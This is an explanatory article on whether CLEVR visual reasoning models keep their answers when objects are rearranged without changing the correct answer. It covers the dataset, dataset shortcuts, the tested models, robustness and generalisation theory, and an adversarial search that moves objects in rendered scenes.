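# Do visual reasoning models survive rearranged scenes? Answer-preserving position changes in CLEVR and what they show about generalisation

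## CLEVR, the models that score well on it, and rearrangements that keep the answer

In visual question answering, a computer program is given a picture and a written question about it and must return the answer. Some questions need only recognition, such as the colour of the one sphere in view. Others take several steps. To answer "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?", a person finds the yellow sphere, finds the cube to its right and names the cube's colour. Computer scientists call this stepwise answering visual reasoning. CLEVR (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning), one of the datasets built to measure it, is a large collection of computer-drawn scenes with automatically generated questions. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced it and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017. Neural networks passed 95% on CLEVR within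 months of that first paper and 99% by early 2018, compared with 92.6% for people.

High scores on CLEVR don't show how the networks reach their answers. One way to find out is to move the objects without changing the correct answer, then ask the question again. A system that works out the answer from the scene should give the same reply. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) applies this test to models published up to 2021, using a second program to search for moves that mislead the model.

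### How CLEVR is built

A CLEVR picture shows between three and ten objects. Each is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", in one of eight colours: gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. That allows 96 different kinds of object. (The summary of the dataset in *Measuring CLEVRness* gives four colours and two to ten objects, which does not match the dataset's own paper.)

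The CLEVR generator first creates a random scene graph, a structured record of every object's shape, size, colour, material and position on the ground, together with the spatial relations between objects. The graphics program Blender then renders the scene, with small random shifts of the camera and the lights. Objects may not intersect, each must be at least partly visible, and the generator keeps a small horizontal and vertical margin between the centres of any two, so that "left of" is rarely ambiguous.

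CLEVR uses four spatial relations: left, right, in front and behind. In ordinary speech these words depend on context and viewpoint, and Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that matched everyday usage, so they defined the relations geometrically. The camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground, defines "behind", and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. The other relations work in the same way. If p_i is the position of object i on the ground and d is the direction pointing to the viewer's left, then object i is left of object j exactly when (p_i − p_j) · d > 0. The distance between the objects doesn't matter, and neither does their depth in the scene, so a sphere in the far corner counts as left of a cube in the foreground if it lies even slightly further left.

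Every question has a functional program, a sequence of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. The operation `scene` returns all objects, and `filter_color` or `filter_shape` keeps those with a given attribute. `unique` checks that exactly one object remains and raises an error otherwise, and `relate` returns every object in a given relation to that one. Other operations count objects, test whether any exist, read attributes, compare values, and combine sets with "and" or "or". The dataset has 90 question families, each with one program template and about four ways of wording it. To make a question, the generator picks a family, fills in the blanks, and runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer.

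Many ways of filling in the blanks give bad questions, which the generator discards. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes lie to the right of the sphere, since "the cube" could mean any of them. If the scene holds only one cube, the question is degenerate, because the cube can be identified without mentioning the sphere. The final dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. The training set has 70,000 of the images, and the validation and test sets have 15,000 each. The project's web page, *CLEVR* (2017), provides scene graphs and programs for the training and validation images but not for the test images. Rearranging a scene and recomputing its answer therefore means using the training and validation sets or rendering new scenes with the public code.

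The human score of 92.6% comes from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They answered 5,500 random test questions, and a majority vote of three workers decided each answer. They scored 96.6% on whether something exists, but only 86.7% on counting and 79% on whether two groups contain the same number of objects. People paid a few cents to count ten small objects can easily miscount, so the overall score is better read as a measure of ordinary attention than as a limit on what people can do.

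### Clever Hans and shortcuts

Researchers built CLEVR with the concern that a model can answer questions correctly without the intended reasoning. A regularity that makes this possible is called a shortcut. For example, a model asked "What covers the ground?" may answer "snow" because people who write questions about photographs tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it. Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, succeeded in a similar way. He appeared to do arithmetic until careful observation showed that he was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

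CLEVR closes off several shortcuts. Everything needed for the answer is in the picture, so outside knowledge does not help. The generator also rejects some questions to keep the answers within each question family roughly evenly spread, which leaves little to guess from the wording. Johnson and colleagues checked this with two baselines that don't use the image. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question scored 41.8%, and a neural network given only the question scored 46.8%. On colour questions both scored near 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours.

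Some bias remained. Scenes of three to ten objects cannot easily produce every count from zero to ten equally often, and the two blind baselines reached 35% and 42% on counting questions. On existence questions, the text-only network scored about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is probably because longer questions list more adjectives, which makes it less likely that any object fits them all and more likely that the answer is "no".

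For rearrangement, the shortcuts inside the picture matter more. If a scene has two cubes and both are brown, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. For each question, Johnson and colleagues computed the shortest cut-down program that still gives the right answer. On questions about attributes, errors rose with the length of that cut-down program, while the length of the full program seemed to make no difference.

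The other shortcut uses absolute position. A question about "a purple cube that is in front of the yellow metal sphere" sometimes has the same answer as one about a purple cube in the front half of the image, so a model can ignore the sphere. When the researchers excluded every question that this shortcut solves, the best network at the time did significantly worse on questions about attributes, and no network beat the one that received only text on counting. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean and relied on absolute image position.

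That conclusion was about networks from 2016, the best of which scored 68.5% overall. Later models score far higher, but a higher score on the standard test does not by itself show that they no longer rely on the half-picture rule. The same generator produces the training and test pictures, so the rule solves about the same share of questions in both.

### The tested models

Mouselinos and colleagues examined seven models, six of them from earlier work.

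*Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the oldest of these models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN). SAN turns the question into a query and uses it to weight regions of the image by relevance. It then repeats the search using what it has found so far, and predicts the answer from the result. SAN predates CLEVR, and scored 68.5% on it in the dataset's own paper and 76.6% in a later implementation that was better tuned and trained end to end.

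*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) introduced Relation Networks (RN) and compared them with that later version. An RN divides the processed image into a grid of cells, labels each cell with its coordinates, and feeds every pair of cells, along with the question, to the same small network g. It adds up the outputs, and a second network f turns the sum into an answer: a = f(Σ g(o_i, o_j, q)), where o_i and o_j are cells and q is the encoded question. An RN is therefore built to compare pairs, but it still has to learn what counts as "left of". RN scored 95.5% on CLEVR.

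FiLM has no such component for relations. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that reads the question and computes two numbers for each feature map of a second network, which processes the image. A feature map is a grid recording how strongly a learned visual pattern appears at each place. The first number, γ, scales the map F and the second, β, shifts it, giving γF + β. The same two numbers apply at every location, and information about place enters through two extra maps that hold x and y coordinates. FiLM reached 97.7% accuracy on CLEVR. RN and FiLM both receive the absolute coordinates of each cell directly, so either could easily represent a rule such as "look in the left half", though they may not learn it.

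IEP and TbD are based on the functional programs. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced IEP, which translates the question into a program, assembles a network from small neural modules, one for each operation, and runs it on the image. IEP scored 96.9% with all 700,000 training programs as supervision and 88.6% with only 9,000. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD, which keeps IEP's program generator but replaces the modules. The TbD modules that locate objects pass one another attention masks, which are heat maps over the image that a person can inspect step by step. TbD scored 99.1%.

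In both systems the program depends only on the question, so moving an object without changing the question leaves the program unchanged. Any change in the answer must come from the modules that execute the program. These modules are learned, although TbD computes "and" and "or" by fixed rules (the minimum and the maximum of two masks). Its module for "left of" is a network trained on examples to approximate the geometric definition.

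MDETR, the latest of the six, is a transformer that takes image features and text features as one sequence (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, *MDETR*, 2021). Its decoder has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, and uses each one to predict a box around an object and the words in the text that refer to it. For question answering, the decoder also receives queries specific to that task (*Exploring Modulated Detection Transformer as a Tool for Action Recognition in Videos*, 2022). MDETR scored 99.7% on CLEVR.

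The central study introduced the seventh model, the State-Input Transformer. It takes the scene graph as input instead of the picture, so it has no vision problem to solve, but it still scored only 96.8%.

| Model | Extra information in training | Published CLEVR accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the copy under test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | none | 68.5 to 76.6 | 72.1 |
| RN | none | 95.5 | 93.2 (retrained) |
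| FiLM | none | 97.7 | 96.2 (retrained) |
| IEP | programs | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| TbD | programs | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MDETR | scene graphs | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| State-Input Transformer | scene graph as input | – | 96.8 |

These are historical figures. They describe specialised systems trained for this dataset, and apart from SAN all of them exceed the human score.

### Rearrangements that keep the answer

Consider a scene of four objects. Let x run from the viewer's left to right and y from front to back, with x = 0 in the middle of the picture. (In CLEVR's own files the axes stand at an angle to the camera, so "left" mixes x and y, but the logic is the same.)

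| Object | Size and material | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | large, rubber | 1.5 | 0 |
| blue cube | small, metal | −2 | 1 |
| green cylinder | large, rubber | −1 | −1.5 |
| red sphere | small, metal | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The question is "How many things are left of the red cube?" and its program is `count(relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_color(red, scene())))))`. It runs from the inside out:

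1. `scene` returns all four objects.
2. `filter_color(red)` keeps the red cube and the red sphere.
3. `filter_shape(cube)` keeps the red cube.
4. `unique` confirms that only one object is left.
5. `relate(left)` returns everything with x below 1.5, which is the blue cube and the green cylinder.
6. `count` returns 2.

If the green cylinder moves right from (−1, −1.5) to (0.5, −1.5), it is still left of the red cube. The program still returns 2, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. If the cylinder moves further, to (2, −1.5), it passes the cube and the program returns 1, so a model that still answers 2 is wrong.

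The first of these moves also makes the half-picture trick fail. Counting whatever lies in the left half of the image gives the correct answer, 2, in the original scene, but gives 1 when the cylinder is at x = 0.5. The correct answer is still 2, and the question is no harder for a person.

In general, let a scene S consist of n objects, each with attributes a_i and a position p_i, and let P be the program of a question. A second scene S′ is an answer-preserving rearrangement of S for that question if it meets three conditions:

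- It has the same n objects with the same attributes, and only the positions differ.
- It is a valid CLEVR scene.
- P(S′) = P(S).

Mouselinos and colleagues enforce the last condition by running the question's program on the altered scene graph and rejecting the scene if the answer differs, so no human judge is needed. They also reject the scene if the program no longer gives an answer, for example because "the cube right of the sphere" now fits two cubes.

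To be valid, a rearranged scene must keep its objects within the dataset's range, from −3 to +3 on each axis. Without this limit, the researchers report, their search program would soon stretch whole scenes until the objects were barely visible, and would cause errors by showing the model pictures unlike any in its training. The scene must also follow the generator's rules on overlap and visibility. Otherwise a small cylinder could be hidden completely behind a large cube, where the program that reads the scene graph would still count it but nobody looking at the picture could.

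The definition compares only final answers. Suppose the green cylinder moves to (2, −1.5) and the red sphere moves to (−0.5, 2). The blue cube and the red sphere are now left of the red cube, so the answer is still 2, although a different pair of objects is being counted. This is an answer-preserving rearrangement, and a more demanding one than a small move that leaves every relation unchanged. Some questions involve no spatial relations at all. The program for "How many red things are there?" doesn't use coordinates, so every valid rearrangement preserves its answer.

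A model's answers can then fail in two ways. They are inconsistent if the answer changes after the move, and the new answer is incorrect if it differs from the program's. A model that outputs 3 both times for the scene above is consistent, but both answers are wrong.

Rearranging a scene tests something different from the classic attacks on image classifiers, which add pixel noise too faint for a person to see. Those attacks require access to the model's input and produce images that no arrangement of objects would give. Moving a cylinder changes the picture visibly, but CLEVR's generator could have produced the new image, so a failure is harder to blame on strange input.

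Shifting the whole image sideways moves every object by the same amount, so all the spatial relations stay the same, whatever the question. A large enough shift would break the half-picture trick too, but it would also leave a blank strip at one edge and might cut off an object at the other. No shift can test how a model responds when objects change their order or spacing.

Changing attributes can interfere with the question itself. If the blue cube is made red, there are two red cubes, so `unique` fails and the question has no answer. If the green cylinder is made purple, the answer is still 2, but the model has a different object to recognise, and a mistake might come from the colour. CLEVR has a separate split, CoGenT, for unfamiliar pairings of colour and shape. If the attributes stay fixed and the model's answer changes, the change of position must be the cause. Moving an object affects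 more than spatial relations, because it also slightly changes how the object looks. Nearer objects appear larger, light falls on a moved object from another angle, and one object may partly cover another.

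## What robustness to rearrangement can and cannot prove about reasoning

When a model changes its answer although the correct answer has stayed the same, Mouselinos and colleagues call it a reasoning failure. Their example is a box between two spheres. A system that correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a box is between the spheres should keep answering "yes" wherever the box moves, as long as the box doesn't pass either sphere. The argument behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

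1. A system that reasons about CLEVR questions works out its answer from the facts that the question's program uses, so its answer stays the same under every answer-preserving rearrangement.
2. The tested model's answer changes under some answer-preserving rearrangements.
3. Therefore the tested model does not reason about CLEVR questions.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Experiments can establish premise 2, but premise 1 is harder to defend. It holds for a system that runs the right program without mistakes on an accurate record of the scene, but not for one that reasons from pictures and occasionally misreads one. The first system gives the same answer both times because the correct answer hasn't changed, while a misreading can change the second system's answer. Premise 2 needs only a single changed answer, so one misread picture would be enough to class the second system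 as unable to reason. Mouselinos and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their results cast doubt on whether models that learn only from data can reason without exploiting the biases of their datasets.

### Consistent answers without reasoning

The reverse inference, from stable answers to reasoning, is even weaker. A program that answers "yes" to every question is consistent, and it loses no correct answers because an answer-preserving move leaves "yes" correct wherever it was correct before. Any model that ignores the picture is just as stable, so the text-only network that scored 46.8% on CLEVR would lose no accuracy under any such rearrangement.

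Requiring high accuracy as well rules out these models, but not a look-up table that stores the right answer for every arrangement. Mouselinos and colleagues note that a network with enough capacity could work this way if it were trained on all possible arrangements. Whether that is realistic depends on the number of objects. On a 7 × 7 grid, two objects have 49² = 2,401 arrangements, which a network could easily memorise. Ten objects have 49¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, which no network could see in training. A model that stays correct on large scenes must therefore have learned some general rule, though not necessarily the one in the program.

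Executing the program step by step is thus sufficient for robust answers but not necessary. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress the same distinction for visual reasoning tasks in general. In one case study, they argue that feedback mechanisms, which earlier work had thought necessary for such tasks, might not be.

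### Moves that should change the answer

A model can also be too stable. Take again the question "How many things are left of the red cube?" and the two moves of the green cylinder, one that keeps the answer and one that changes it. Four simple systems would respond as follows:

| System | Original scene (correct: 2) | Cylinder at x = 0.5 (correct: 2) | Cylinder at x = 2 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
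| runs the program | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| looks up a stored answer for every arrangement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| always answers "2" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| counts whatever is in the left half of the picture | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A test needs both moves to catch both faults. The answer-preserving move exposes the half-picture rule but not the constant answer, so the answer-changing move is needed for that. The answer-changing move isn't enough by itself because the half-picture rule happens to give 1 as well. Even with both moves, the test can't distinguish the look-up table from the program.

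Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) formally defined these two faults in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Let D(x) be a classifier's output for input x, and let o(x) be the true label according to an oracle, such as a human judge. The classifier is too sensitive if changing x to x* alters D but not o, and too invariant if the change alters o but not D. In CLEVR, the functional program serves as the oracle for both kinds of change.

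Jacobsen and colleagues showed how far excessive invariance can go by building an image classifier that can run backwards, turning a full set of internal values back into a picture. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining internal values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave them exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 29.5%, close to that of common networks at the time. They attribute the fault partly to the usual training objective, which rewards features that predict the label but does not reward using everything relevant to it. The same objective gives a CLEVR model no extra reward for finding the yellow sphere if the half-picture rule already gives the right answer.

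Training a model to be stable can make this worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits, including one with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, the guarantee ruled out any wrong answer after changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It assumed that changes of this size never turn one digit into another, and they can. The researchers made 100 altered images automatically, all within the limit, and asked people to label them. The model gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the people on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. Among the automatically altered images that people did see as a new digit, an ordinary network with no defence agreed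 with them on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks trained or designed to resist small changes. (Some of those five were built for smaller or different changes.)

This trade-off comes from using pixel distance to decide which changes are harmless. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. In CLEVR, the program computes the answer from the scene graph, so it can tell exactly which moves preserve the answer, however far an object travels. Training on rearranged scenes with correct labels therefore need not make a model too invariant. But Mouselinos and colleagues reject every scene whose answer changes, so their game can find only excessive sensitivity.

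Other tests of visual question answering combine changes that preserve the correct answer with changes that flip it. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) contains over 190,000 pairs of questions about real photographs, divided into six tests, none of which moves an object. In four of the tests, the correct answer stays the same when the question is reworded, its options are reordered, a word is replaced with a broader or narrower one, or the image background is blurred, masked or cropped away. In the other two, the correct answer flips because the second question contains a negation ("Are there no apples in this picture?") or an antonym.

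Jimenez and colleagues count a model as self-consistent on a pair if its two answers relate as they should, whether or not they are correct, and they report separately how often both answers are right. Of the six then-current models they tested, ViLBERT had the highest self-consistency on reworded questions, at 86.4%, but it changed its answer as it should have in only 18.7% of the pairs with a negated question. No model exceeded 28.1% on those pairs, while people reached about 89%. A model that ignored the word "no" could score very well on reworded questions while failing all the negated ones.

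### What a changed answer leaves open

When a model wrongly changes its answer, the change doesn't reveal the cause. The model may use the half-picture rule, but an error in perceiving one object or executing one step could also be enough.

Recognition errors alone can make a system lose correct answers when objects move, even if its reasoning is faultless. Suppose a system runs the correct program without mistakes but misreads each object with a probability of 2%. If a scene has five objects, errors are independent, and any misreading makes the answer wrong, the system is right on 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of scenes. If the objects move and it reads the new picture afresh, it is again right about 90% of the time, so it loses about 10% of the answers it had right before.

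However, its overall accuracy stays the same, because about 8.7% of all items go from right to wrong and another 8.7% go from wrong to right. A study that counts only lost answers will report a 10% loss, while one that compares total accuracy before and after will report none.

Searching for failures enlarges the effect. If a system is 98% accurate and an adversary can try 100 independent rearrangements of each scene, the chance that the system gets all 100 right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the adversary succeeds on about 87% of scenes. Higher accuracy lowers the adversary's success rate, but more tries raise it again. At 99.1% accuracy, the published figure for TbD, 20 tries would produce at least one error on about 17% of scenes, and 100 tries on about 60%.

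The independence assumption is unrealistic, and the true number of changed answers could be lower or higher than it predicts. If a network always mistakes one particular purple cylinder for a blue one, it makes the same error before and after the move, and fewer answers change. If its errors cluster where objects partly hide one another, an adversary can learn to create such scenes and will change more answers than these figures suggest. Separating poor vision from poor reasoning takes other evidence, such as an analysis of the model's internals or results from a model that receives the scene graph and so cannot misperceive the scene.

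### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Write f(S, q) for the model's answer to question q about scene S, and R(S, q) for the set of all answer-preserving rearrangements of S for that question, including S itself. Four properties then need separate definitions:

- Accuracy on the original distribution is the probability A that f(S, q) is correct when the CLEVR generator produces S and q.
- Average robustness is the probability that a model which is right about S is also right about a scene drawn at random from R(S, q).
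- Worst-case robustness is the share of items for which the model is right about every scene in R(S, q).
- Systematic generalisation is correct handling of new combinations of parts, when training included each part but not the combination.

Nobody can check every scene in R(S, q), so a study measures worst-case robustness against the hardest scene that its search finds. The result is an upper limit on the true worst-case robustness, because a better search could only lower it.

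High accuracy nearly guarantees high average robustness if the new positions are drawn as the generator would draw them, given the same objects, question and answer. The rearranged items then have the same distribution as the originals, so a model with accuracy A gets the same share of them wrong, 1 − A. In the worst case, all those errors fall on items it previously got right, and it loses (1 − A)/A of its correct answers. That is 0.9% for a model with 99.1% accuracy and 4% for one with 96.2%. This limit applies to any model, including one that relies on a shortcut. High average robustness does not guarantee high accuracy, since a program that always answers "yes" has perfect average robustness and poor accuracy.

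High accuracy does not guarantee worst-case robustness. A model that fails on one in every thousand arrangements of each scene has an accuracy of 99.9% and a worst-case robustness of zero. Accuracy is always at least as high as worst-case robustness, because R(S, q) includes S itself.

Rearrangement does not test systematic generalisation. It keeps the objects and the question, so it never adds a combination of attributes that the original item lacked. A model could handle every arrangement of familiar objects and still fail on a colour and shape it had never seen together. Another model could do well on most new combinations yet fail on some rare arrangements.

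### When robustness limits the error on new data

Under certain assumptions, there is a proof that robustness limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide all possible examples into K separate cells, fixed before training. A learning method is robust to degree ε if, whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. With n training examples and losses between 0 and M, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

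|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The first term accounts for differences within a cell. The second accounts for the chance that the training set contains too many examples from some cells and too few from others. The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from a single distribution and that new examples come from the same one.

For CLEVR, a natural cell would contain all arrangements of the same objects with the same question and answer. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, ε shows whether rearranging any training scene can change whether the model answers correctly. Using the formula this way creates two problems.

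The number of cells is far too large for the bound to be useful. With about 700,000 training questions, the second term falls below 1 only if there are fewer than about 505,000 cells, and it reaches 0.1 only at about 5,000. There are roughly 29 trillion ways to choose ten objects from CLEVR's 96 kinds, before counting the questions. The training questions also aren't independent, since about ten of them share each picture. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, proved a tighter version that depends mainly on the number of cells that occur in the training data. This helps when many examples share a cell, but in CLEVR almost every training item would have its own.

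The other problem is ε. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that a single wrong prediction can push it to 1, and the formula then allows any error rate. Rearranging one training scene so that the model gets it wrong would be enough. They replace the maximum over all cells with an average over the training examples, and give one version based on the worst example in each cell and another based on a typical one. Applied to CLEVR, these versions come close to worst-case and average robustness as defined above. They no longer become uninformative after one error, but they keep the penalty for having many cells, so they don't give a useful guarantee here either.

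Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning method generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", which requires only that the average loss on nearly all large test sets stays close to the training loss. A model can meet that condition and still fail on rare arrangements, so a model that an adversary can fool has not necessarily failed to generalise. The theory does not cover systematic generalisation, where test data differ from training data by design. Xu and Mannor only conjecture that a similar result holds when the two distributions differ slightly.

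A program can also generalise in this sense while performing badly. The program that always answers "yes" has the same loss throughout each cell, so its ε is zero. The formula guarantees only that it will do about as badly on new questions as on old ones.

### Slips and inability

People also make mistakes on tasks they understand. Cognitive scientists separate competence, what someone can do under good conditions, from performance, what they actually do when other factors interfere. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the study of language. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of a person whose view is blocked, who can't read the page but has not lost the ability to read.

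Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks when their strange errors reflect a deep difference from human minds and when they are only superficial. For CLEVR, the reply to the argument would be that a model may have the right procedure but answer wrongly because it misperceives the scene, as in the five-object example. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* gives some support for the general idea, citing work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental task demands can hide what a model is able to do.

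*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Premise 1 makes this mistake easy, because it requires an answer that never changes. People scored 92.6% on the CLEVR test, and nobody concluded from their error rate of about 7% that they couldn't reason about cubes and spheres. An error rate of 1% therefore can't by itself show that a network is unable to reason about them.

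The reply has limits, though. If any error can count as a slip, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Anyone who calls errors slips should be able to name the interfering factor and show that the errors disappear without it. The negation errors in *CARETS* don't look like slips of this kind, since they were tied to one word and the models did much better on ordinary questions about the same photographs. Training did reduce them. When Jimenez and colleagues added 95,000 questions built from their own templates, about a tenth of the training set, self-consistency on negation rose from 28.1% to 90.5% for a model called LXMERT. Its accuracy on the standard validation questions barely changed, from 70.7% to 70.6%, so the standard score did not reflect the improvement. The network was able to learn negation but had not done so before the added training.

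A single error rate therefore cannot distinguish a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes from a model that uses a shortcut. If their accuracy is high, both lose few correct answers on random rearrangements. Under adversarial search, both lose more the longer the search runs. The two differ in which scenes they get wrong. A reasoner with poor recognition should make errors when objects are small, distant or partly hidden, and people may well make mistakes on some of the same scenes. A model that uses the half-picture rule should make errors when an object crosses the middle of the picture without changing the answer, even if every object is in plain view.

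A researcher could test this by choosing only moves that make the half-picture rule give the wrong answer. The system with 2% recognition errors would still be right about 90% of the time, but a model that relied entirely on the rule would always be wrong. Moves of the same length that don't cross the middle would serve as a control, because they change the objects' appearance about as much but leave the rule's answer correct.

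## Adversarial search for arrangements that fool the model

A researcher has to suspect the half-picture rule before choosing moves that defeat it, but an automated search can find failures without that guess. The search changes the scene, checks whether the model's answer changes too, and then tries more changes like those that worked. The number of failures it finds depends on how effective the search is as well as on the model.

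### Changing colour, light and position

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) searched for failures in IEP, a model that turns each question into a program and runs it on the picture. They chose 100 test images on which IEP had answered every question correctly, and altered the scenes before Blender rendered them. They could change the brightness and position of three lamps, and each object's colour, rotation and position on the ground.

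The search tried to make IEP's original answer less likely while changing the picture as little as possible. It minimised the sum

L = Z + λ‖ΔY‖²

where Z is the probability that IEP gave to its original answer, ‖ΔY‖² measures the change in the pixels, and λ sets how much that change counts. Blender can't report how a small change to a lamp or a cube would affect L, so Zeng and colleagues estimated it. They shifted one parameter up and down by a tiny amount δ, rendered both versions, and divided the difference in L by 2δ. This method needs IEP's probabilities. Such a tiny shift hardly ever changes the answer, but it does change the answer's probability slightly.

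Within 500 steps, the search changed IEP's answer on 22 of the 100 targets. An attack that could change each pixel separately succeeded on 66 in the same number of steps, and on 93 within 1,200. Moving a lamp or a cube changes many pixels together, so the search has much less freedom. Zeng and colleagues stopped at 500 steps to save computing time and expected a better search method to find more failures, so 22 is a minimum.

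They also used a simpler renderer that allows exact gradients. With it, joint changes to lighting, material and surface direction succeeded in 90.67% of cases, close to the 96.33% for pixel attacks. This renderer can't move objects, so the result is little evidence about rearrangement. Most of the success came from surface direction, which reached 83.67% alone. The search could set surface direction separately at each point of the image, almost as freely as it could set pixels.

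Even the Blender result is only partly about position. In many of the successful cases, the search mainly changed the colour of the object the question asked about, which could make a different answer correct. Zeng and colleagues recognised this risk and checked for it by looking at the pictures themselves, but they did not run the question's program on the altered scene.

Mouselinos and colleagues removed both difficulties. Their adversary can only move objects, and they use the functional program to check whether the correct answer has stayed the same. They also dropped the requirement that the picture look almost unchanged, so an object can move across the scene.

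### One round of the game

The test is a game between the tested model and the adversary. A round has five steps:

1. The tested model receives the original picture and question and gives its first answer.
2. The adversary receives the scene graph and the question, and proposes a displacement for every object.
3. The researchers' software checks that the new scene is valid and that the program still returns the original answer.
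4. If both checks succeed, Blender renders the scene, and the tested model answers the same question about the new picture.
5. The adversary receives a reward that depends on the two answers and the correct one.

The adversary processes the scene with a Relation Network that takes a list of objects instead of a picture. Mouselinos and colleagues first trained this network to answer CLEVR questions, reaching 97.6% accuracy, and then used its internal representation of the scene and question to choose moves. Ten output units, called heads, each control one object, and any spare heads have no effect. Each head produces two probability distributions over seven possible displacements, one for x and one for y, and the program draws a value from each. That gives 49 possible moves for one object and 49^k for k objects. The researchers also tried continuous displacements, but the seven discrete ones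 worked better.

The scene checks come from CLEVR's own generator. The centres of any two objects must be at least 0.25 units apart, with a margin of at least 0.4 along the left–right and front–back directions. At least 200 pixels of every object must be visible. Mouselinos and colleagues describe scenes that pass these checks as "visually fair", which they define as having no occlusion, but the pixel rule allows partial occlusion. A large cube can have much of its surface hidden behind another object and still show 200 pixels.

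Moving every object at once risks breaking the margin rule. If a program placed ten objects at random in the scene's 6 × 6 area, the chance that they all kept the margin in one direction would be (1 − 9 × 0.4/6)^10, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance that they all kept it in both directions would be about 1 in 90 million, compared with about 17% for four objects.

The rewards are as follows:

| Outcome | Reward |
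|---|---|
| The tested model changes a correct answer | 1 |
| The tested model changes a wrong answer | 0.1 |
| The answer stays the same | −0.1 |
| The new scene fails a check | −0.8 |

In the earlier scene, where the red cube stands at x = 1.5 and the green cylinder at x = −1, the correct answer to "How many things are left of the red cube?" is 2. Suppose the seven displacements are whole units from −3 to +3 and the tested model first answers 2. Moving the cylinder by +1 preserves the correct answer, so the adversary receives 1 if the model now answers anything else and −0.1 if it answers 2 again. Moving the cylinder by +3 takes it past the cube, which changes the correct answer. The software then rejects the scene before Blender renders it, and the adversary receives −0.8.

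If the model's first answer had been 3, the adversary would earn a reward of 0.1 for any move that changed it, even to the correct answer.

The penalty for invalid scenes encourages small moves. A small move that always passes the checks but never changes the model's answer gets a reward of −0.1. A larger move might change a correct answer in 10% of the valid scenes it produces. Its average reward in valid scenes is then 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, so its overall average is higher than the small move's only if more than about 86% of its scenes are valid. This may help explain why Mouselinos and colleagues found the successful changes "surprisingly minimal".

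### Learning from the answers alone

The adversary learns by trial and error, using a method called advantage actor-critic. The actor is the part that chooses the moves. The critic is a small network that predicts the reward for each scene and question. The difference between the actual reward R and the critic's prediction V is the advantage, and training adjusts the actor to reduce

−(R − V) × log π(move)

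where π(move) is the probability that the actor gave to the move it made. If the advantage is positive, this makes the move more likely next time, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose the critic predicts −0.05. A changed correct answer then has an advantage of 1.05, an unchanged answer −0.05 and an invalid scene −0.75. The critic meanwhile learns to bring its predictions closer to the rewards.

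Each episode lasts one step. The adversary proposes a complete rearrangement, receives its reward and starts again from an original scene.

The formula needs the value of R but not its slope, so the training program never has to calculate how a small movement of a cube would affect the picture or the tested model's internal values. In their conference slides, Mouselinos and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks, which needed the model's gradients, its output probabilities, a differentiable renderer or a particular wrong answer to aim for. Their adversary needs only the model's answers, so the same procedure works for a network such as FiLM, a program-based system such as TbD and a transformer such as MDETR.

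The search requires the scene graph, the question's program and software that can render any new arrangement. Mouselinos (2025), in *Visual and Language Reasoning in Deep Learning Models*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the CLEVR study, calls the approach universally applicable to open and proprietary systems. That is true of access to the model, but nobody could run this version of the search on a photograph of a real kitchen, which comes with neither a scene graph nor a program.

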